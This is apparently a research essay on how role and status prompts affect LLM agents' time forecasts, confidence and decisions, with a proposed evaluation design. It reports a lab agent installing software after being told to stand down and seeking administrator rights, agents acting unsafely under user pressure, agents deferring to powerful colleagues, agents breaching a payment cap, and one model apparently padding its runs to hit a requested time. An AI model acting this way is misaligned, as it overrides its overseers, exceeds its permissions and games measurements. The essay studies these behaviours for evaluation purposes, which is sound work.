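A model may also act in ways that don't match its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models decline to answer questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. The stated confidence was often informative, but the models mostly kept answering even when the penalty was high. If an agent does the same, a role could raise its stated confidence without changing its decisions, because it would have tried the task anyway.

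Barkan and colleagues got a different result with coding contracts. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 saw its results, its average predicted chance of success fell only slightly, but the share of contracts it accepted dropped to about half. A small change in confidence can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour when many decisions are near the threshold for accepting. The stakes never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether models adjust to a larger penalty.

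A role can also change a model's actual chance of success. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested three models as agents on five kinds of task, using 23 personas that included chief executive, manager and labourer. Scores on database and operating-system tasks usually moved by 2% to 5%. Scores in a strategic card game fell by up to 26 points, although the largest drop came from a persona based on geographic origin, not rank. On household planning tasks, GPT-4o mini did worst as a labourer, while Qwen3 did best as a student and worse as a developer.

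These results don't show a consistent benefit from high status. The version without a persona also left out the short exchange that introduced the persona, so some of the change may have come from the extra text. A persona may also have less effect when the task has a strong story of its own. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the story around a task could trigger habits that overrode the persona's instructions.

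### How much time to ask for and when to stop

A shorter time estimate can do harm if it becomes a limit. Suppose moving the company's database takes 60 minutes, and the company stops the agent when its estimated time runs out. Without a role, the agent estimates 90 minutes and finishes. If a role shortened its estimates by 37.5%, as in Weick and Guinote's formatting experiment, it would estimate about 56 minutes, and the company would stop it just before it finished. If the agent's usual estimate were 180 minutes, the role would shorten it to about 112. The agent would still finish, and the company could schedule its next job more than an hour earlier.

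Deciding whether to stop also depends on a threshold, but the agent may face this decision repeatedly. Suppose a working database is worth $100 to the company and each extra hour of work costs $20. Another hour is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of fixing the database. If the true chance is 15%, the agent should stop. If a role raises its estimate to 25%, the agent continues, and the company loses an average of $5 per extra hour.

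If the agent doesn't change its estimate after each failed hour, it will keep working until it succeeds. With a 15% chance of success each hour, that takes 6.7 hours on average and costs $133 for a result worth $100. The agent loses money by repeating the same mistake, much as Llama did by continuing to play the slot machine. A two-hour limit would cap the cost at $40, whatever the agent believed.

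### Would other agents question a lead agent's schedule?

Some systems have a lead agent that plans the work and other agents that carry it out or check it. If giving the lead a powerful role made it schedule too little time, the other agents could correct this only if they objected and the lead revised the schedule.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested how status affects persuasion between agents. The study used six models and 14 pairs of roles, such as manager and employee or lead developer and junior developer. One agent tried to change the other's mind on a subject such as health or finance, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. In every model, persuasion worked more often when the higher-status agent was the persuader.

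| Model | Success from lower status | Success from higher status | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 points |

Other agents might therefore be slightly less likely to challenge a schedule from a lead agent than the same schedule from a junior agent, and slightly less likely to act on a junior agent's objection. But the study did not measure time estimates or any other forecasts. Even the higher-status agents failed at least 69% of the time, and the differences were smaller in larger models from the same family.

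Telling the agents to ignore status reduced the difference for GPT-5 to 0.2 points, but it also cut persuasion almost to zero. Only 1.6% of lower-status agents' attempts to persuade succeeded. An agent that nobody can persuade can't be talked into a bad schedule, but it would also ignore a colleague who correctly pointed out that the last backup had failed.

The lead agent's failure to change its position may be as much of a problem as other agents' deference to it. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found that agents in authoritative roles kept their positions while ordinary agents adjusted theirs. Roles based on expertise had more influence than those based on formal rank, so calling the lead an expert could make its schedule harder to challenge than calling it an executive.

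Agents may also agree just to fit in. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a meeting room, after telling each model that others preferred the fruit it didn't. Four models gave in more often when the vote carried their name than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to being named but conformed much more when its vote would affect a later evaluation. Collecting each agent's time estimate privately, before it sees the lead's, should reduce this pressure.

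A job title may matter less than what its holder can do to the other agents. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had agents from ten models investigate a technical incident after a colleague wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The agents ended up blaming the supplier in 1.7% of investigations when the colleague was an intern, and in 20% when the colleague was a vice-president who controlled the investigator's staffing and performance review.

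With the vice-president, 26 of 120 investigators opened no records, compared with 3 of 120 with the intern. All 42 investigators across the experiment who opened no records reached a wrong conclusion. Investigators rarely published a conclusion they privately rejected. The vice-president's cases had the most errors but also closed fastest, in 36 minutes on average compared with 43 or 44 in the other conditions, so a company that judged its agents by speed would favor that arrangement.

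Ma and colleagues then tested the colleague's title and power separately in 48 further runs. Giving the colleague control over the investigator raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while changing the title from engineer to vice-president lowered it by 8 points. The difference is only suggestive (*p* = .07 for power) because the test was small and two of its three models were chosen for having been easily swayed before. An independent check of the evidence before publication was more clearly effective, as none of 20 new runs with the check blamed the supplier. Checking the lead agent's schedule against records of past work might also help.

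### Trusting and warning prompts

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of different ways of describing an agent's authority in a prompt, in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated work situations, such as closing a building permit while an inspection was still outstanding. Another model played a user who pressed the agent to go ahead. They ran each situation once with a trusting prompt and once with a warning prompt.

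The trusting prompt told the agent that, within normal operations, "you are trusted to operate independently". The warning prompt described actions outside normal operations as "rare and strictly prohibited" and told the agent to pay attention to the risks of its actions. Across both prompts, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs.

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but by very different amounts. The two Claude models had little room to improve because they were unsafe in fewer than 10% of runs overall. The warning helped least in situations with misleading information or long sequences of steps. An agent that relies on a false record that every inspection has passed may not treat the warning as relevant.

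The experiment had no neutral prompt, so it can't show which of the two conditions caused the difference. Many studies of power in people have the same limitation. *Mind the GAP* (2026) avoids this problem by including a neutral prompt alongside one that stresses safety and one that encourages the agent to use its tools.

The two prompts also differed in more than the trust they expressed. The warning banned certain actions, so its effect could come from the model following instructions rather than from feeling less trusted, or some equivalent of that feeling. "You are a senior executive" neither bans nor permits any action, so its effect could be much smaller.

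### An agent that exceeded its authority

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a university research lab that installed software without permission in 2026. Its standing instructions were to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". Neither instruction had priority, and no rule covered installing software.

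The agent had recommended the software earlier that day. After a second agent objected, the head of the lab decided against it, and the first agent acknowledged a message telling it to stand down. Six hours later, the head of the lab sent the first agent an article about the software to discuss. The agent took an ambiguous "continue" as approval and began the installation at once. When a step failed, it tried another that needed more access. Within 12 minutes it had installed 107 components, overwritten a list of its own tools and attempted a command that required administrator rights. The system blocked that command, and the head of the lab told the agent to stop.

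It is unclear whether the instruction to be resourceful, which resembles the "bias to action" in OpenAI's recommended prompt, caused the agent's behavior. The agent also had wide access to the computer, an earlier preference for the software, an enthusiastic article about it and an ambiguous reply. Any of these could have been necessary, and nobody repeated the episode with one of them removed. The agent might have done the same without the instruction, or might have asked first if the reply had been clearer.

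A single incident also can't show how common such incidents are. The agent had worked for about two weeks with similar access and no comparable incident on record, but that is a short time in which to observe a rare event. The agent's explanations don't establish the cause, because it first described the episode as a technical failure and later, under structured questioning, as a breach of policy. One of the two authors also built and ran the system, although the authors relied mainly on its logs.

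### Do permissions matter more than prompts?

There is a good case that prompt wording matters little compared with permissions and budgets. At the university, the instruction to ask first didn't stop any commands, but a permission check stopped the last one. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept prompts and policies the same and changed only whether models could use tools. Some models that followed the rules when they could only write text broke them once they had tools. Permissions also work even if nobody can predict how a model will interpret "executive".

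Written warnings are less dependable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents instructed to behave fairly sometimes kept exploiting a shared system when they benefited from doing so and nothing in the system prevented it.

The opposing view is that small biases add up over many decisions, even when the agent is authorized to make each one. Suppose an agent forecasts 100 one-hour jobs. If each forecast is randomly 6 minutes too long or too short, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about an hour. If every forecast is 6 minutes too short, the total is 10 hours too short.

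A small increase in the failure rate also matters more over many jobs. If a role raised the chance of a serious mistake from 1% to 2% per job, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 independent jobs would rise from 63% to 87%. Ten test jobs would probably be too few to detect the difference.

Permissions for single actions don't prevent this. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, five customer-service agents could each approve up to $20 for a customer, but the company capped total payments to that customer at $40. In 47 of 60 runs, individually allowed payments added up to more than $40. The average total was $63 under mild performance pressure and $72 under strong pressure. The strong-pressure condition combined different wording with warnings from a manager and other changes. After a repair to the workflow, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap.

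Limits on the total therefore address much of the concern about accumulation, but they don't prevent waste below the limit. In the earlier example, a role that lost 0.04 points per task would lose 40 points over 1,000 tasks, and each decision could be within the agent's permissions.

A steady bias is also the easiest kind to correct. After 100 jobs that each ran 6 minutes over, the company could add 6 minutes to the next forecast. A role's effect would be harder to correct if it varied with the model, the wording and the task, as the effects of roles on other behaviour do. But if the bias varied in direction, the errors would partly cancel out over many jobs.

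Permissions probably deserve attention first because they limit the damage from any mistake. When a company moves one database, keeping the old copy until someone has checked the new one matters more than whether the prompt calls the agent an executive. A company whose agents plan thousands of moves has more reason to measure the effect of calling them executives, since an error of even a few minutes per move could disrupt its schedule.

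## How should an evaluation test for the effect?

The missing experiment would give a model several roles and, in each one, have it forecast how long the same tasks will take it and then do them. This is difficult because a prompt that changes the model's role can easily change something else too, such as whose time the model estimates.

### Roles and authority

An evaluator should vary the role label and the granted authority separately. The model gets either no role or the role of a junior employee, a senior employee or an executive. In each case, it either must ask before making a consequential change or may decide for itself, which gives eight conditions. The roles should come from one occupation so that they differ mainly in rank. For the database move, they could be "a junior database engineer", "a senior database engineer" and "the executive in charge of database engineering".

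The software that runs the agent should enforce the difference in authority, because a sentence in the prompt might only change how the model represents its standing. When the agent needs approval, an automatic approver could grant every request after exactly two minutes. The agent could then do the same work with or without the approval requirement, and the evaluator could subtract the waiting time. The prompts for the two conditions should use similar words, such as "You must ask for approval before changing live data" and "You may change live data without asking for approval".

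These invented forecasts show why the experiment needs both factors.

| Role | Must ask | May decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 27 min |
| Junior | 30 min | 27 min |
| Senior | 30 min | 27 min |
| Executive | 30 min | 18 min |

Here, the authority to decide shortens most forecasts by 10%, and the executive title has an effect only when it comes with that authority. An evaluator who compared only a junior engineer who must ask permission with an executive who may decide would find that the executive's forecasts were 40% shorter, but couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the title.

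### Keeping everything else the same

Every condition should use the same question, and the question should specify whose time to estimate. Otherwise, an executive role could triple a forecast just because the model estimated a person's time instead of its own. One version is "How many minutes will you, the AI agent, spend working on this task, not counting time spent waiting for approval?" Reminding the model that it is an AI agent may weaken the role, though. A smaller set of forecasts using "you" without "the AI agent" would show what happens in ordinary use.

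The role should contain no words that name an outcome, such as "fast", "decisive" or "careful", because the model could follow them as instructions. The tasks should look nothing like a published experiment on power, in case the model recognises the experiment and reproduces its result.

The evaluator should word each role in several ways, because swapping one verb for a near-synonym can shift forecasts by about 10%. They could write five sentence patterns, such as "You are ..." and "In this conversation, you act as ...", and use each pattern with every role. If a pattern lengthens all forecasts equally, its effect cancels out when the evaluator compares roles.

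The forecast should come from a separate session, as in AgentTime, because a model that could see its own forecast might try to match it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records they could classify, the agent seemed to finish early and then explicitly slept. An agent that treated its own forecast as a target in this way would seem to forecast accurately. Fable 5.1 finished on time in only 4% of runs, so letting models see their forecasts would inflate the measured accuracy of some much more than others.

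The forecasting session should also limit how much the model can investigate. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models could inspect a software project before predicting how many tokens they would need to fix a bug in it. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the fix. If a model investigated more in one role than in another, its two forecasts could rest on very different amounts of information. The simplest solution is to give the model only the task description.

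### Why compare the role with an unrelated persona?

Even an irrelevant name can change a model's answers, so the experiment needs a fifth role that is unrelated to power and described at the same length as the others, such as a gardener from a small town. Suppose forecasts average 30 minutes with no role, 25 minutes for the gardener and 24 minutes for the executive. The executive's forecasts are 20% shorter than those with no role, but only 4% shorter than the gardener's.

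Telling the model that its rank has no bearing on the estimate may not be enough. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, a September 2026 study, found that similar statements often fail. The researchers changed one trait of a simulated user and checked whether unrelated choices changed too. For example, they switched the user from preferring variable sales to preferring stable sales, then asked whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine or a muted pewter phone case. They counted a choice as shifting if its probability changed by more than 15 percentage points.

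The researchers tested five open models in 477 invented situations. When the prompt gave the user a clear preference on the unrelated matter, the choice shifted in 0% to 3.6% of situations, depending on the model. When the prompt said the user had no preference, it shifted in 37.7% to 76.3%. They call this difference the neutrality gap. The model can follow a stated preference, but a statement of neutrality does nothing to counteract the other trait's influence.

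The gap can distort an experiment's main result. In another test, a simulated investor with no colour preference chose between a risky fund and a stable one. Making the investor risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised the chance of choosing the risky fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund had a muted one. Swapping the colours reduced the effect to 69.5 points. Three of the five models had large gaps of this kind, and the other two had almost none.

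Asking a model whether a detail affects its answers is also an unreliable check. Two of the models with large gaps still reported correctly, at least 97% of the time, that the investor had no colour preference.

The study did not measure time estimates, but they could be just as vulnerable. The word "executive" might shorten a forecast through its associations with wealth or age, and an instruction to ignore rank wouldn't necessarily prevent that. The neutrality gap also means that no control persona is certain to be neutral. Gardening, for example, might suggest patience and lengthen forecasts. Averaging results across several unrelated personas would be safer.

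### What to record

The main measure is the natural logarithm of the forecast ratio. For a 30-minute forecast of a 10-minute task, it is ln 3, or 1.10. Logarithms also make it easy to separate two effects of a role:

change in log forecast ratio = change in log forecast − change in log actual time

Suppose the executive role cuts a forecast from 30 minutes to 24 and the actual time from 10 minutes to 8. Both logarithms fall by 0.22, so the ratio of forecast to actual time stays at 3. An evaluator who looked only at the forecasts would wrongly conclude that the role had made the model more optimistic.

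The evaluator has to decide in advance how to handle missing answers and zeros, since neither has a logarithm. Fable 5.1 gave no number for 6 of AgentTime's 222 tasks and forecast zero minutes for two others. Asking for seconds instead of minutes should prevent most zeros. The evaluator should count missing answers separately for each role, because a role can make a model more or less likely to refuse.

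In the forecasting session, the evaluator should also ask the model for its probability of success, and can then use the task's own tests to check whether it succeeded. The evaluator can use these results to calculate overconfidence and the Brier score for each role. Changes in the success rate are harder to detect than changes in forecasts, because each run gives only a yes or a no. Assuming all runs are independent, an evaluator would need about 385 runs in each role to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%.

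Testing how well the model predicts obstacles requires two lists. Before the task, the model lists what could go wrong. Afterwards, raters who don't know the model's role read the logs and list what did go wrong. If the model lists six obstacles, the raters list four, and two appear on both lists, the model predicted half of the obstacles that occurred, and a third of its predictions were correct.

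An agent that stops early will run into fewer problems, which could make its foresight look better than it is. The raters can avoid this by combining the problems from every run of a task into one list and comparing each role's warnings with that list.

Finally, the evaluation should record which option the model chose. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues is a useful precedent because the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept the work. An evaluator with both answers can compare how often the model accepts contracts in each role at the same level of confidence. Suppose that, among contracts it gives a 60% chance of success, the model accepts 80% as an executive but only 40% as a junior engineer. The executive role has then made it more willing to take risks. If the acceptance rates were equal at every level of confidence, any extra contracts it accepted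 as an executive would come from higher confidence.

### How many tasks does the experiment need?

The evaluator gives both roles the same tasks and, for each task, subtracts one role's log forecast from the other's, so that long tasks don't dominate the result. A forecast that is 10% longer gives a difference of ln 1.1, or 0.0953. A 10% difference is a sensible minimum to look for, since swapping a verb can have about the same effect.

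The difference will vary from task to task. Assume that its standard deviation is 0.4, so that for about two-thirds of tasks, the change in the forecast is within a factor of 1.5 of the typical change. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / 0.0953² ≈ 138

The formula compares the effect with the standard error of the average difference, which is 0.4/√*n* for *n* tasks. If the role had no effect, the average difference would be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so that is the cut-off for significance. A true effect of 1.96 standard errors would pass the cut-off only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving 0.0953 = 2.8 × 0.4/√*n* gives 138 tasks.

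Detecting larger effects takes far fewer tasks. A 37% reduction, like the difference in Weick and Guinote's formatting experiment, is a log difference of −0.46, and the formula gives about six tasks for an effect of that size. The real minimum is closer to eight because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. Even eight tasks would be too few to represent the variety of work that agents do.

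The figure of 138 tasks applies to one comparison of forecasts between two roles in one model. Detecting a 10% shift for other aims or under other assumptions requires more tasks.

| Aim or assumption | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Compare forecasts in two roles | 138 |
| Compare three roles with a control, using a stricter cut-off for each | 184 |
| Test whether authority changes the effect of a role | 276 |
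| Compare forecast ratios, if log run times have a standard deviation of 0.3 | 294 |
| Compare forecasts in two roles, if the standard deviation is 0.8 instead of 0.4 | 553 |

Comparing forecast ratios takes more tasks because an agent's actual time varies even when the prompt stays the same. This variation could well be larger than assumed in the table. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that an agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run of a task as in another. A small pilot that repeats some forecasts and runs would give better figures for the formula.

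Adding tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from wording. Suppose the effect of "executive" varies between sentence patterns with a standard deviation of 0.08. Averaging five patterns leaves a standard error of 0.036, about as large as the 0.034 that comes from using 138 tasks. To draw conclusions about rank in general, not just in those five patterns, an evaluator needs more patterns as well as more tasks.

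A result that isn't statistically significant can still rule out a large effect of the tested prompts on the tested model. If the average difference across 138 tasks were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -7% to +7%.

Testing five roles at two levels of authority on 138 tasks would take 1,380 runs, or about $21,000 per model, based on the cost of runs in AgentTime. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran AgentTime's 222 tasks once with each of three agents and no time limit, which cost about $10,000 in model access at list prices, or $15 per run. Forecasts cost much less than runs, so an evaluator could collect them first and run only a sample of the tasks if the roles didn't change the forecasts. The sample would still be necessary because a role could change the actual time without changing the forecast.

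*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how to analyse the results. The researchers compared 37 prompts with a plain control prompt, using four models and 100 questions about future events. They published their plan in advance and compared each prompt with the control on the same question and model. They also corrected for the number of prompts, since about two of the 37 would pass the 5% cut-off by chance if none had an effect.

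### Do records of past tasks help?

A second version of the experiment would test a remedy based on the outside view. Before forecasting, the model would read how long the same agent had taken on, say, ten similar tasks. The evaluator should try this with every role, because recalling past durations removed the effect of power in Weick and Guinote's scenario experiment. If reading past durations does the same for models, the executive's forecasts should move closer to the gardener's.

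A version with the same durations shuffled among the ten tasks would also help. If shuffled records work as well as correct ones, the model has learned only the typical duration, not which past tasks the new one resembles. The records should also improve forecasts more than simple arithmetic does. If a model's forecasts are usually three times too long, dividing them by three is easy and needs no change to the prompt.

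Garikaparthi recommends keeping a log of actual durations and looking up similar tasks instead of relying on a model's own estimate. After feedback on one past task, GPT-5's individual forecasts were still off by a factor of two to four.

Simply asking a model to take the outside view seems to do little. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to start from "the historical frequency of similar events". It improved the Brier score, typically a little over 0.2, by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The models date from 2024. They also had to supply the frequencies themselves, so giving them real records might work better.

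Even one example can help a model judge which tasks will use more tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts and its actual output tokens was 0.39 when the prompt included a worked example of a forecast and 0.12 when it didn't. But the researchers wrote the example by hand, so the benefit may have come from seeing how to break a task into stages. The model forecast too few tokens both with and without the example.

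Studies of effort estimates in software teams come closer to using real records. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave four models five past items from the same project, along with each item's story points, a measure of relative effort. The examples improved the models' estimates across 16 projects.

Maha, Rahman and Roy (2026), in *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, retrieved the most similar items for each new estimate, which is closer to how a person would look up a comparable job. With a small Llama model on 23 projects, this method beat older ones only some of the time. They searched only earlier items, and any test of this remedy should do the same, because a real estimator can't look up future work. Both studies judged the models against the teams' own estimates, not actual times.

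Records may be more useful for estimating a range than for a single best guess. Ouyang and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on past runs and compared its forecasts with those GPT-5.4 made before starting work. On a set of software tasks, their average errors were similar, at 144,000 tokens for the predictor and 152,000 for the model. But on tasks they ran repeatedly, the predictor's 90% ranges contained the actual result 82% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the model's. The remedy experiment should therefore ask for a range as well as a single forecast, although this result for tokens may not hold for minutes.

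A record of past successes and failures could also reduce overconfidence, as it did for some of the models Barkan and colleagues tested. But those models became only slightly better at predicting which contracts they could complete.

### What should evaluators report about the system prompt?

The software around a model, or harness, adds its own system prompt and tools, which can change the results considerably. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set time on the same tasks in two harnesses. It finished within 5% of the requested time in 61% of runs in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code. The Claude Code runs also went through a different provider, so the system prompt may not have caused the difference. An evaluation should still report the harness along with the model's name, because the choice of harness may have halved the score in this test.

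The simplest solution is to publish the whole system prompt for every condition, including any text that the harness adds. The appendix of *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* does this for its forecasting prompt, which includes the sentence "Each action you take is somewhat expensive". That sentence could make an agent do less work or predict that it will do less. A summary such as "a standard prompt for a coding agent" would have left that sentence out.

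A company that wants to keep its prompt private could publish only the sentences about the model's identity, temperament and authority, or report how the scores change when those sentences are removed. In either case, it should describe the permissions that the software enforced, because two agents with the same prompt are not comparable if only one had to wait for approval.

An evaluation of time estimates should also record the exact question, any example answers, the model's reasoning setting, and how fast the provider was running the model. Speed matters because it can change the forecast ratio even when the forecast stays the same. If a provider's new machines halve the time a task takes, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 3.

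Each evaluator could also run some shared tasks with no role and a standard question, to make scores from different roles comparable. Suppose one evaluator reports a forecast ratio of 2 with an executive role, and another reports 3 with no role. If the first evaluator gets 3 on the shared tasks without the role, the role probably explains the difference. If the ratio is still 2, something else, such as slower machines, is more likely the cause.
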